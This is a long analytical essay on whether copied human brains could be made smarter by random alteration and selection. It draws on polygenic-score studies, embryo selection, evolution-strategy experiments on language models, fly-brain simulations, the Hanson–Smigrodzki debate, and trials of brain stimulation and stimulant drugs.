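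A polygenic score is the sum of a person's genetic variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, followed 10,000 white British children and found that such a score predicted almost none of the variation in ability in infancy but 12% by early adulthood. People with a polygenic score higher than 98% of the population's would have an average IQ of about 110, and nearly a quarter of them would have an IQ below 100.

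Some of that prediction doesn't come from the person's own genes. Parents with higher scores may also have more money and books, so a child's polygenic score partly measures the home. Comparing siblings removes most of this effect, because they grow up together and differ genetically only through the random shuffling of their parents' DNA. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes such a comparison in twins followed from age 7 to 26. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues found that about half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families. That share was smaller for height and body mass.

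Estimates of this loss differ. A company that sells polygenic scores compared 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found that the correlation fell by only about 12% within families, although it hasn't disclosed exactly how it calculates the scores. Van den Berg and colleagues compared nearly 10,000 people with their parents and found that the effects of variants within families closely matched those in the whole population. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, also give replication within families as a reason to trust the associations. So the variants, or others close to them on the same chromosome, seem to affect intelligence, but anyone who selected on today's scores could gain noticeably less than the headline figures.

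Van den Berg and colleagues found that people with more rare mutations that disable or damage a protein tend to have lower scores, and they used such mutations to link 26 individual genes to intelligence. Earlier studies found that a mutation of this kind in one of the most important genes can lower scores by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, or about 4 to 15 IQ points. *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance* reports that the harm is greatest in young children and weakens as they grow up.

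Natural selection explains much of the contrast. Common variants have been passed down through many people over thousands of years, and one that did serious harm would probably have stayed rare. New mutations haven't been filtered this way, and neither have the critics' random changes, so the large supply of mildly helpful common variants is no evidence that random changes would often help. The results for rare variants don't show how often random changes would help either, because researchers deliberately study mutations that seem likely to break a protein.

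### Combining the helpful variants

The common variants support one of the critics' conclusions, that human brains could be much better than any that now exist. People differ in which helpful variants they have, and nobody has much more than half of them.

A simplified calculation can use only the 620 variants from the largest study and assume that they are independent and equally important, and that the helpful version of each is present in half of all copies of the genome. Everyone has two copies, so a person can have at most 1,240 helpful versions. The average person would have 620, with a standard deviation of about 17.6, and the highest count among eight billion people would be only about 730. A person with all 1,240 would be 35 standard deviations above the average count, and the chance of one being born naturally would be one in 4^620.

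*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay by an advocate of genetic enhancement, turns this into a forecast. A polygenic score that explains 12% of the variation in intelligence has a correlation of about 0.35 with it, which the essay rounds down to a third. If someone could assemble a genome with a score 10 standard deviations above average, the resulting person should be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points, above average in intelligence. To match the top-ranked living person, whose IQ is about 195, the genome's score would have to be 18 standard deviations above average. That is far beyond any natural score, but there seem to be enough variants to reach it.

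The essay also answers the Algernon argument by giving reasons why evolution hasn't already assembled such a genome. Natural selection is too weak to remove every harmful variant, and at some point it may have started to act against higher intelligence.

There are two reasons to doubt the forecast. If half of the 12% reflects differences between families, the gain from the same genome falls from about 52 points to 37. Many of the 620 variants are also probably only markers that tend to be inherited with the variant that has the effect, so editing them would do nothing.

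The more basic problem is that researchers estimated the effects from people who mostly lie within two or three standard deviations of the average. Adding the effects together predicts differences within that range fairly well, but no one has observed a person at 10 standard deviations, let alone 18. If variants each help by making neurons a little more excitable, a hundred of them together might cause epilepsy. In Fisher's model, too, changes that help separately can overshoot the best state when combined. On this evidence, a gain somewhat beyond the most intelligent living people seems plausible, but a figure such as 35 standard deviations only shows how large the gain would be if the effects kept adding up.

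### Has natural selection recently raised human intelligence?

One critic in the online dispute argued that natural selection had significantly raised human intelligence within tens of generations, so selection among emulations should easily raise theirs. Another commenter offered Ashkenazi Jews as the example, but the hypothesis that they evolved higher intelligence is contested.

Such a change is arithmetically possible. With a heritability of 0.6, a population's average would rise by 10 points in 20 generations if the parents in each generation, counted once for each child, averaged about 0.8 points above that generation as a whole. But the claim lacks evidence that this happened. The Flynn effect, the rapid rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, isn't such evidence, because it took only a few generations and researchers mostly attribute it to changes in schooling, health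 and other conditions.

Ancient DNA provides more direct evidence. In 2024 the geneticists Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the genomes of 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years with those of 6,510 living people. Natural selection seems to have favoured combinations of variants that are associated today with higher intelligence scores, higher household income and more years of schooling.

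This is evidence that the variants became more common, but it doesn't establish that people became more intelligent, because nobody tested intelligence in the Bronze Age. The researchers measured the variants' effects in modern industrial societies and noted that it is unclear which traits were useful in the past. The variants may have spread because they improved health or affected when people had children. A variant's effect can also depend on the environment, as the effects of Tryon's selected genes did. A variant that helps children in school today might not have helped children who herded goats.

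Scores can also mislead because populations in western Eurasia have migrated and mixed repeatedly, and differences in ancestry can distort both the estimated effects of variants and the comparison over time. The study used methods meant to separate selection from mixing, but a small error repeated across thousands of variants can still add up to a large change in a score. Ten thousand years is also about 350 to 400 generations, many more than the critic had in mind.

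Even a confirmed rise would support the critics only indirectly. It would mean that selection can increase intelligence by acting on existing genetic variants in people, whose brains grow from their genes. The twin studies and breeding experiments already make that likely.

### Why an owner can't simply breed emulations

Copies of one scan have no inherited differences for selection to act on. If someone tests a million unaltered copies, their scores will differ only through luck and through whatever has happened to each copy since it began. Suppose that luck shifts a typical score by 5 IQ points. The highest score would be about 24 points above the original's true ability, but new copies of the top scorer would be no better than the original, apart from anything the top scorer had learned.

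Selection therefore can't work until somebody alters the copies. Copying then preserves even favorable combinations of alterations, so h² in the breeder's equation becomes the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than luck. If the alterations spread the copies' abilities by one IQ point around an unchanged average, and luck spreads their scores by five, that share is about 4%. The top scorer among a million copies would appear to have gained 25 points but would really have gained about one. Retesting the highest scorers would help to find the best. Random alterations would also lower the average, so the real gain would be smaller still.

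An owner with scans of a thousand people could choose the best one, but would have no way to combine the inherited strengths of the top ten. Breeders can combine the strengths of two animals because each gene from one parent has a matching gene from the other, and the offspring can function with either version. Two adult human brains don't match neuron by neuron, so an owner who took half the connections from a mathematician and half from a novelist would have no reason to expect a working mind.

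Editing an emulation's genes wouldn't help much either, because that can't regrow an adult brain. The owner would also have to simulate the brain's growth. Hanson thought in 1994 that early technology would probably be unable to create a baby's brain from scratch, or even to scan a child's brain and correctly model its development. He also expected children to be a poor investment once this became possible, because adult copies could start work immediately.

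Some genes do still act in adults, for example by affecting how readily neurons fire, and an owner could imitate their effects by changing the model of each cell. The essay on amplification discusses the biological equivalent, editing the genes in an adult's brain cells. Its guess is that this could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active and some periods of learning have passed. An emulation would avoid the difficulty of delivering the edits to billions of cells, but not the other two problems.

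If someone learned to simulate the growth of a brain from its genome, the evidence from breeding would apply almost directly. An owner could edit the genome, grow a new mind, raise it and test it. But each candidate would need a whole simulated childhood, and the owner would need a model of how genes build a brain, which is much more than emulating a finished brain requires.

### Choosing embryos before the scan

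One commenter in the dispute proposed improving the people whom scanners will copy. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a clinic can read each one's DNA and transfer the one with the highest polygenic score. This method relies on existing genetic variants and normal growth, so it avoids both problems above. It should also produce far fewer damaged minds than altering brains at random.

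The gain from one round of selection would be small. Siblings' polygenic scores have only about half the variance of unrelated people's scores. With a score that explains 12% of the variation in intelligence, choosing the best of ten healthy embryos would add about 6 IQ points on average. If half of that 12% comes from differences between families, the gain is about 4 points.

An employer would usually do better to scan the parents than their children. By the breeder's equation, a couple who both had IQs of 160 would have children averaging about 136. Choosing the best of ten embryos would raise that average to about 142, still well below either parent. Some of their children would be far above this average, but an employer choosing among billions of adults can already pick people who were lucky in that way.

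Assembling a genome with many more helpful variants could raise IQ much further. If the essay's estimate of 50 points is right, a child of the same couple would have an expected IQ of about 186. The main obstacle, according to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, is that nobody knows how to give a cell with such a genome the chemical marks that an embryo needs to develop normally.

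Growing up can't be hurried either. A child conceived now would be 25 in about 2052, and breeding another generation would take about another 25 years.

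## Experiments that alter artificial networks at random

Breeding can't alter a brain that has already grown, but researchers can copy a trained artificial neural network, change every connection in the copy and test the result. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight, and the language models behind chatbots have billions of them. Since 2025, several groups have added random noise to the weights of trained language models, scored the altered copies and used the scores to improve the models. This is the closest anyone has come to the procedure that Hanson's critics propose. The models often became much better at the tested task, sometimes with only 30 altered copies per round. But much of the gain seems to come from bringing out skills the models already had.

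### How an evolution strategy works

The main method is called an evolution strategy. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to use it successfully on all the weights of models with billions of them. Each round goes as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number, drawn from a normal curve, to every weight in each copy.
2. Give all the copies the same problems and record their scores.
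3. Rescale the scores so that their mean is zero and their standard deviation is one. Copies that did better than average now have positive scores, and the others have negative ones.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its rescaled score, average the results, and add a small multiple of this average to the original weights.

The weights change by (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is that copy's rescaled score and α sets the size of the step. The experimenter then discards all the copies, but even the failures are useful, because the model moves away from the noise that made them fail. In the procedure that critics usually describe, the best copy survives and the rest contribute nothing.

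Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared it with reinforcement learning, the usual way to improve a trained model, which makes the model more likely to repeat answers that earned a reward. Both methods used the same number of test problems. These are some of the results, as percentages of puzzles solved:

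| Model | Weights | Before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

These models had already learned a great deal from ordinary training. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) also used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from scratch. They tried between two and 1,048,576 copies per round and found that this training needed large numbers of copies. Their best model needed 3.40 bits per character to encode unfamiliar text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model trained in the standard way. Lower is better, but both results are poor, since large language models need less than one bit. Random changes and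 selection can therefore build some ability from nothing, but they built very little in this experiment, even with up to a million copies per round.

Sarkar and colleagues could run so many copies because they didn't draw a separate random number for every weight. A network stores most of its weights in rectangular grids. In the simplest version of their method, each row and each column of a grid gets one random number, and each weight changes by the product of its row's and column's numbers. For a grid 4,096 weights wide and high, 8,192 random numbers replace nearly 17 million. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that at this width the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the random variation in the update, under a simplified model of how scores respond. The owner of an emulation might be able to do something similar by giving each neuron one random number as a sender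 of signals and another as a receiver.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

In Fisher's geometric model, an experimenter who combines the exact scores of N copies can reduce the squared distance to the best state by a fraction N/(N + n) per round, where n is the number of dimensions. If all seven billion weights mattered equally, 500 rounds with 30 copies would close about a millionth of the distance. To close half of it in that time, n could be no more than about 11,000. The models' rapid improvement therefore suggests that only a tiny fraction of the possible directions of change matter much for these tasks.

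Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, studied the course of such a run. They trained the seven-billion-weight Qwen model on 800 Countdown puzzles or 800 small Sudokus, with 30 altered copies per round for 500 rounds. At first, many copies did better than the model they came from. Partway through, nearly all of them did worse, but the model kept improving.

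This can happen because each copy's noise consists of billions of small random numbers, so its overall size is almost the same in every copy. Moving the weights away from a good set therefore lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences between scores depend partly on whether the noise happened to point slightly in a useful direction. When Dailey and colleagues tested the same noise at different sizes, copies that scored relatively well with large noise also tended to do so with small noise.

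Averaging then preserves the useful part of the noise and shrinks the rest. In Dailey and colleagues' calculation, the useful movement per round doesn't depend on the number of copies, while the irrelevant movement is divided by the square root of that number. With 30 copies, the model moves about √(7 × 10⁹/30), or 15,000, times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. It keeps working because most of those directions hardly affect its performance. Irrelevant steps also partly cancel over time. After 500 rounds, they add up to about 22 times one round's movement, while useful steps that all point the same way add up to 500 times, so the ratio of irrelevant to useful movement falls to about 700.

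Dailey and colleagues also tried updating the model with only the best copy's noise, shrunk to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than when they combined all 30 copies. If they had kept the best copy with its noise at full size, as the critics' procedure would, the model would have got worse in the later rounds.

Smaller noise produced more copies that beat the original, but the model improved more slowly. A tiny change in the weights can make a model start an answer differently and get a different result, so its score changes unpredictably. When the noise is small, these changes in score obscure the difference between good and bad directions. An emulation's test scores would vary in the same way, since a slightly different brain might notice a different clue first. Its owner might therefore learn more from large alterations that impair every copy than from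 small ones that improve some.

Other studies also suggest that few dimensions matter. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that a few directions account for most of the improvement. Cognizant, where several of them work, adds in its summary, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), that larger models have fewer such directions. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite an experiment in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters.

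*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method "ineffective and unstable" at this scale because a random direction in billions of dimensions is almost at right angles to the useful one. The geometry is correct, and Dailey and colleagues' ratio of 15,000 reflects the same fact. But movement at right angles is a problem only if it does harm, and in their runs it mostly did not. It may do harm eventually, since Liang and colleagues report that scores often rise and then decline if training continues with the same settings.

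Thirty copies are not always enough. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model with half a billion weights got worse at school mathematics problems when eight or 16 copies were used, and kept improving only with 32 or 64. The number of copies mattered less for larger models. The number needed also depends on how the test is scored. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), earlier researchers managed with a single pair of copies when they used a finely graded score, while pass-or-fail marks seemed to require about 30. With pass-or-fail marks, two copies that fail the same problems get the same result, even if one came closer to succeeding.

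These estimates of effective dimension are all for models that already had most of the abilities they needed. Sarkar and colleagues' experiment suggests that creating abilities from scratch takes many more copies. So an employer who wants an emulation to use its existing skills better may need to search only a few dimensions, while one who wants a kind of thinking that no human has may need to search far more.

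### How often a random change helps

The argument of Hanson's critics depends on helpful changes being common enough to find. Gan and Isola measured how common such changes are in language models. They made 500 copies of each of several Qwen models, adding random noise five times as large as Qiu and colleagues used, and counted how many copies did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that did so rose from 0% for the model with half a billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%.

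Fisher's geometric model can't produce such high shares of helpful changes, since its random changes always help less than half the time. Some of Gan and Isola's copies may only have tied with the original, but many others clearly beat it. Gan and Isola conclude that large models are surrounded by versions that do better on these tests. That is possible because the models' original training rewarded them for predicting all kinds of text, not for doing well on Countdown.

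Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a much smaller network whose task was to continue curves. When they tested it on straight lines, random changes did not help if the network had no previous training. If it had trained on many kinds of curve, some altered copies were much better than the original at continuing straight lines. If it had trained only on straight lines, it was already almost perfect, and random changes did not improve it.

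According to the Algernon argument, evolution has already made most of the easy improvements to the brain. If that is true of general problem-solving, the brain resembles the network trained only on straight lines. For a skill that neither evolution nor the scanned person's life has developed much, the brain might be more like the network trained on many curves, and an employer might find improvements easily.

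Gan and Isola found that the benefits of their method increased with model size but levelled off in larger models, and also as they tested more copies. The increase may therefore not continue up to the scale of a human brain, which has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, some 3,000 times as many as the largest of these models has weights. Training matters as well as size, because random changes to untrained language models achieved almost nothing at any size they tried.

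### Better minds or better voting

Gan and Isola turned their finding into a method called RandOpt. They altered each of 5,000 copies once, kept the 50 that did best on 200 practice problems, and combined those 50 copies' answers to each new problem by vote. On Countdown, this raised the score of OLMo 3, an open-source model with seven billion weights, from 64.8% to 85.0%. The best copy alone was much less effective.

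Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, repeated the experiment and obtained similar gains, but then showed that they didn't need to alter the weights. A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, by giving every possible one a score. Dufour and colleagues left the network alone and gave each "copy" its own fixed set of random adjustments to those scores, so that one copy slightly favoured some words and another favoured others. They also tried simply asking the unaltered model each question 50 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. These are the percentages of correct answers for OLMo 3:

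| Method | Countdown | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model, one answer | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 |
| Vote of the 50 best copies with altered weights | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| Vote of the 50 best copies with altered word scores | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 |
| Vote on 50 answers from the unaltered model | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| The 50 best altered copies averaged into one model | 68.4 | 87.6 | 62.0 |

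Most of the gain for this model therefore came from voting rather than from better networks. An employer might do nearly as well by consulting 50 unaltered copies of an emulation, if they had diverged enough to make different mistakes. Selection helped more in weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were too often wrong for a vote to work. Experiments on image recognition found even less evidence of better networks nearby. When Dufour and colleagues randomly altered an image network's weights, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

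This criticism applies much less to evolution strategies, which improve a single model that answers alone. The last row of the table also involves averaging altered copies, but it is only weak evidence against these strategies. Dufour and colleagues averaged once and used only the best copies, whereas an evolution strategy takes hundreds of small steps and also learns from the worst ones.

Training can also pass the benefit of a vote on to a single model. Gan and Isola trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on answers written by its 50 best altered copies. It then solved 74.9% of the school mathematics problems on its own, compared with 58.8% before and 76.4% for the vote. Similarly, an unaltered emulation could study the work of its altered copies. It would get some of the benefit without the risk of random changes to its brain, although it could learn only what a normal brain can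 learn.

### Whether the gains are general

The scores overstate many of these gains. Gan and Isola examined how a three-billion-weight Qwen model improved on school mathematics. About 19 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12 points came from problems it had got wrong. An emulated mathematician can already format answers as instructed, so only the second kind of gain would be worth much to an employer.

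Selection can also find copies that are merely better at guessing. In one of Dufour and colleagues' tests, a small model had to sort chemical reactions into ten classes. Voting without selection never got more than 6.9% right, while the selected copies with altered weights got 24.9%. But these copies chose the most common class 76% of the time, and a model that always chose it would have got 31.9%.

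Gan and Isola also compared 500 altered copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. Copies that gained most on one task tended to do worse on others, and this specialisation was stronger in larger models. The random changes did not raise the copies' abilities together, so nothing like *g* appeared. If brains are similar, selecting emulations on one test would produce people who do better on tests in that subject but are probably not more intelligent.

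Repeated rounds may make this worse. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that models improved by an evolution strategy lost a significant part of their earlier abilities. The strategy changed many more weights than reinforcement learning did, and the overall change was orders of magnitude larger. Dailey and colleagues report that Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the weights drift almost exactly as far as a random walk would take them. The drift does little harm to the tested skill, because selection would correct such harm, but nothing protects untested skills.

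Qiu and colleagues got a more favourable result for an evolution strategy when they rewarded a model only for giving short answers. Reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, but the evolution strategy did not, and it changed the model's behaviour less for a similar reward. They suggest that an evolution strategy favours weights that still do well when changed slightly, which makes loopholes in the test harder to exploit. However, they measured changes in how the model answered questions, not whether it kept unrelated skills.

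None of the experiments on trained models selected copies for their average score across many unrelated tasks, which would be the nearest equivalent to selecting for general intelligence. Sarkar and colleagues' small model had the broadest task, predicting text of all kinds, and also required the most copies.

### Single weights that can ruin a model

A model can still work well after random noise is added to every weight, but changing a single weight can stop it working. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reported that setting one particular weight to zero could leave a model unable to produce sensible text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that such weights are critical in two earlier OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion weights. It also found that the effect doesn't extend to every modern model, and that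 large size alone doesn't show that a weight is critical.

These results are compatible, because setting a weight to zero removes it completely, whereas an evolution strategy typically changes it by about 0.001, which is a tiny fraction of a large critical weight. The owner of an emulation could likewise alter many connections slightly instead of a few drastically. A healthy brain probably has no single critical synapse, since its synapses constantly appear and vanish, but studies of brain damage show that it does have critical regions.

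Small changes can add up to a total loss of ability. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained model's weights as lying in a basin. Models within the basin perform almost identically, but a model loses all its abilities once its weights leave it. If brains have a similar boundary, test scores might give little warning before a series of random changes crossed it. Saved copies would limit the loss to the last few rounds.

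### Simulated fly brains

Fly-brain simulations are closer to emulations in structure, because researchers build them from maps of real brains. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The model accurately predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, towards it. Finding the necessary neurons is a kind of damage study, which shows what parts the behaviour depends on but not whether a change could make the fly better at feeding.

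*A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, an earlier simulation study, tested a much larger disturbance. It compared a network of 20,089 neurons and about a million connections with a version whose connections had been shuffled at random. When synapses were made to weaken temporarily with heavy use, the real wiring settled into stable activity, while the shuffled wiring produced seizure-like firing. This is evidence that the arrangement of connections matters, which nobody in the dispute denies. Shuffling destroys that arrangement, so the result doesn't show how a brain would respond to slight changes in the strengths of its existing connections.

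Someone could try an evolution strategy on a simulated fly now, but a higher score would be hard to interpret. Brunton and colleagues showed that a virtual fly can walk even with a worm's nervous system in place of its own. Selection might therefore raise the score by making up for the simulation's faults, without showing how to improve a real fly.

### How an emulated person would differ

Language models probably have more room for easy improvement than people do. Their training consists largely of predicting text, and researchers then test them on puzzles it never specifically rewarded. A scanned expert has practised the relevant work for decades and already corrected many of the faults that practice can correct. Reinforcement learning also improved most of the language models in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, so random changes were mostly a better way to get a kind of gain that training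 could already produce. The critics' argument depends on gains that continue after an emulation has learned everything it can by studying.

The method can probably handle spiking cells. Standard training calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the result, which is difficult when a cell either fires or doesn't. An evolution strategy needs only each altered network's score, and *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies Sarkar and colleagues' version to artificial networks of spiking cells. But signals in a brain circulate continuously, so a change that made many neurons slightly too excitable could cause a seizure, a danger with no equivalent in language models.

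A greater difference is that brains keep learning. A language model's weights stay fixed during testing and use unless someone trains it again. An altered emulation would start to change at once. It might learn to make better use of the alteration, or its brain might gradually undo it. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines how further training on the original kind of data reverses what a small language model has learned from a narrow task. An emulation that returned to ordinary life after many rounds of selection on puzzles might similarly lose its advantage. An employer could avoid this by reloading the improved version for each short task, but then the emulation would never learn from its work.

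Testing an emulation would also take far more computing. A single current AI chip could hold about 20 copies of a model with seven billion weights, while one emulation might need the memory of thousands of chips. Gan and Isola tested 2,000 altered copies of OLMo 3 in 3.2 minutes on 200 chips. Each run by Dailey and colleagues tested 30 copies on 800 problems in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 12 million attempts. If an emulation needed one subjective minute per attempt, the same run would take about 23 subjective years of nonstop work across all copies. That might be affordable for an improvement that an employer could then give to a million workers. But 800 puzzles of one kind would not show whether the altered mind could still plan a project, remember a conversation or learn a new job, and testing those abilities could take weeks or months for each copy in every round.

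## Changes chosen with partial knowledge of the brain

The owner of an emulation could avoid many of those tests by choosing changes that are likely to help. Hanson assumes only a limited set of tweaks will be possible, because he expects people to copy brains long before they understand them. Critics doubt that anyone could know enough to emulate a brain and still know too little to improve it. Neuroscientists' attempts to improve living brains partly test this doubt. They have produced dozens of strains of mice with better memories, but the gains in healthy people have mostly been small, narrow or impossible to repeat.

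### Copying without understanding

Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting software. A programmer who ports a program has to know what each instruction does, but not why the instructions come in that order. Similarly, someone could have a good model of every small unit in a brain without any idea how the units together produce an argument or a joke.

One critic tried to make this sound absurd by comparing it to replicating a working car perfectly without understanding anything about how it works. But with a good enough scanner and metal printer, someone could copy a car without knowing what the gearbox is for. Simulating a moving car takes more knowledge, such as how petrol burns and how hot metal expands, but not the knowledge needed to design an engine. The person running the simulation could still widen the simulated fuel pipe and see whether the car went faster.

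An emulation's owner would likewise know what each part does to its neighbours, and therefore what could be changed, but not which changes would help. Hanson is right to distinguish these two kinds of knowledge, but the critics are right that knowing what each part does makes it much easier to find out which changes help, because the owner can try a change and observe the result.

How much the owner could change depends on how small the model's units are. The owner could alter the receptors (the molecules that detect chemical signals) at each synapse only if the model includes them. A model that only reproduces the outputs of a cluster of cells would not, even if it behaved just as well.

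### Hanson and Smigrodzki on spaghetti code

Hanson defended this position in June 2016 against Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of an online mailing list. In their exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, he asked Smigrodzki to imagine dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, all doing similar jobs and available only as object code. Object code is the machine instructions that a computer runs, without the names and comments that help people read a program. Hanson thought it would be very hard to work out a general-purpose financial program from these examples, and that working out a generic human mind from brains would be hard for the same reason.

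Smigrodzki replied that old programs differ in language and approach, whereas emulated people would differ from one another only in minor ways. Human brains do share the same regions and types of cell, which would help anyone comparing scans. Individual connections vary more, since two adult brains don't match neuron by neuron. Smigrodzki added that whole sciences describe the brain, and that Hanson's scenario assumes enormous progress in them. But the scenario requires progress only in describing cells and their connections, and people could become very good at that while still explaining thought badly.

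Smigrodzki mainly argued that brains organise themselves. On this view, a few general principles act on generic tissue and experience, and the result is far larger and more complicated than the principles. Anyone who knew the principles could therefore build a mind without deciphering the result. Hanson answered that plenty of software also learns from data, and that dozens of old statistical programs would be no easier to decipher than the financial ones. Nobody knows either whether the principles would work without much more detail.

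The size of the human genome supports part of each argument. Its three billion letters would fit into about 750 megabytes, while a running emulation might need two or three million times as much memory, so the instructions for growing a brain are far more compact than the brain itself. But they are hardly a small number of principles, since even if only 1% of the genome mattered for the brain's organisation, that would be as much text as a program of nearly 200,000 lines.

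Smigrodzki cited brain–machine interfaces as evidence that the brain is modular (made of parts that work fairly independently). Engineers can use a few hundred electrodes and some software to read signals from the brain and move a limb, bypassing the spinal cord, the cerebellum and other structures. Hanson replied that this one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software, and called the idea that brains are vastly easier to modify "wishful thinking". The example does show that engineers can replace a part near the brain's output without understanding the rest. Reasoning may be harder to separate into parts, since studies of brain damage link general intelligence to several regions and to the white matter between them.

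They also disagreed about software rot, the tendency of programs to become harder to change as programmers patch them over the years. Hanson expects something similar to happen to minds as they age. Smigrodzki thought an emulation could keep its most important memories and attitudes and clear out the clutter. Hanson replied that programmers have had limited success rejuvenating old software by restructuring it.

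Ageing is the easier part of this problem for someone who wants more intelligence, because the emulation's owner can go back to a young copy. The improvements are harder to deal with, because each one changes a system that nobody fully understands, and going back to an unmodified copy would mean losing them. If minds do rot like software, each improvement might make the next one harder to find.

Most of the exchange, though, is about building a generic mind or renewing an old one, and a modest improvement requires much less knowledge. Someone with only the object code of an old payroll program could still give it more memory, or change how many records it handles at once, and time the result.

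### Electrical stimulation

The simplest way to alter a healthy person's brain is to pass a weak current through the scalp. This technique, transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), makes the cells under one electrode more excitable and those under the other less so. In 2012 Chi and Snyder reported that it produced a large improvement on the nine-dot puzzle, in which people try to join a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Nobody solved it before stimulation or with a sham current, but 14 of 33 people did after ten minutes of current meant to quieten the left anterior temporal lobe and excite the right one.

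Aycicegi-Dinn, Göral and colleagues (2026) could not repeat this result in *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) and the 9-dot problem*. In their first study, one of 24 people solved the puzzle with real stimulation and one of 26 with sham stimulation. When they followed the original procedure more closely, two of 13 people in each group solved it. Across both studies, about 8% of each group succeeded. If the true success rate with stimulation were 14 in 33, the chance of so few successes in the stimulated group would be about one in 200,000.

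Other uses of tDCS have done slightly better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, combined 23 trials in which healthy adults trained on mental tasks while receiving either a real or a sham current. Stimulation improved working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time, by 0.19 standard deviations, or about three points on a scale like that of IQ. The gain was 0.42 on tasks that people had practised but only 0.13 on other working-memory tasks, too little to distinguish from zero. There were also too few trials to establish that these two figures differ. Of the 40 sets of results that Wang and colleagues rated for bias, only one had a low risk.

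In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) tested a randomly varying electrical current on people learning mathematics. They divided 72 young adults into three groups. One group received the current over the front of the brain, another received it over the parietal lobes further back, and the third received no current. For five days, all three groups practised solving some problems by an unfamiliar method and memorising the answers to others.

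Stimulation at the front made people faster at working out answers. At the start, they took an estimated half a second less than the roughly three seconds people took without it. This lead tended to shrink over the five days, so the current may have helped people reach a given speed sooner rather than raising the speed they could eventually reach. Stimulation at the front had no reliable effect on memorised answers, and stimulation further back had no reliable effect on either kind of answer.

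People with weak links between the frontal and parietal lobes gained most from the stimulation. They would normally have learned more slowly, but with stimulation they did as well as the others or better. Stimulation seemed to harm people whose links strengthened during the training. Each group had only 24 people, so other researchers need to repeat these more detailed results. If the results hold, an employer who scanned only outstanding mathematicians might gain little from a change that mainly helps slower learners.

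Stimulation can also improve one ability while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one area helped people learn new numerical material but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effects.

### Stimulant drugs

Stimulants change the levels of signalling chemicals such as dopamine throughout the brain. Their effects on healthy people are mixed. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis of methylphenidate (Ritalin) that found some benefit for memory but no significant improvement in attention or in executive function, the control of one's own thinking.

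Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task closer to difficult work. Each problem presented items of different weights and values, and the solver had to find the most valuable set that fit within a knapsack's weight limit. In a double-blind trial, forty people attempted eight such problems twice on each of four days, at least a week apart, after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo.

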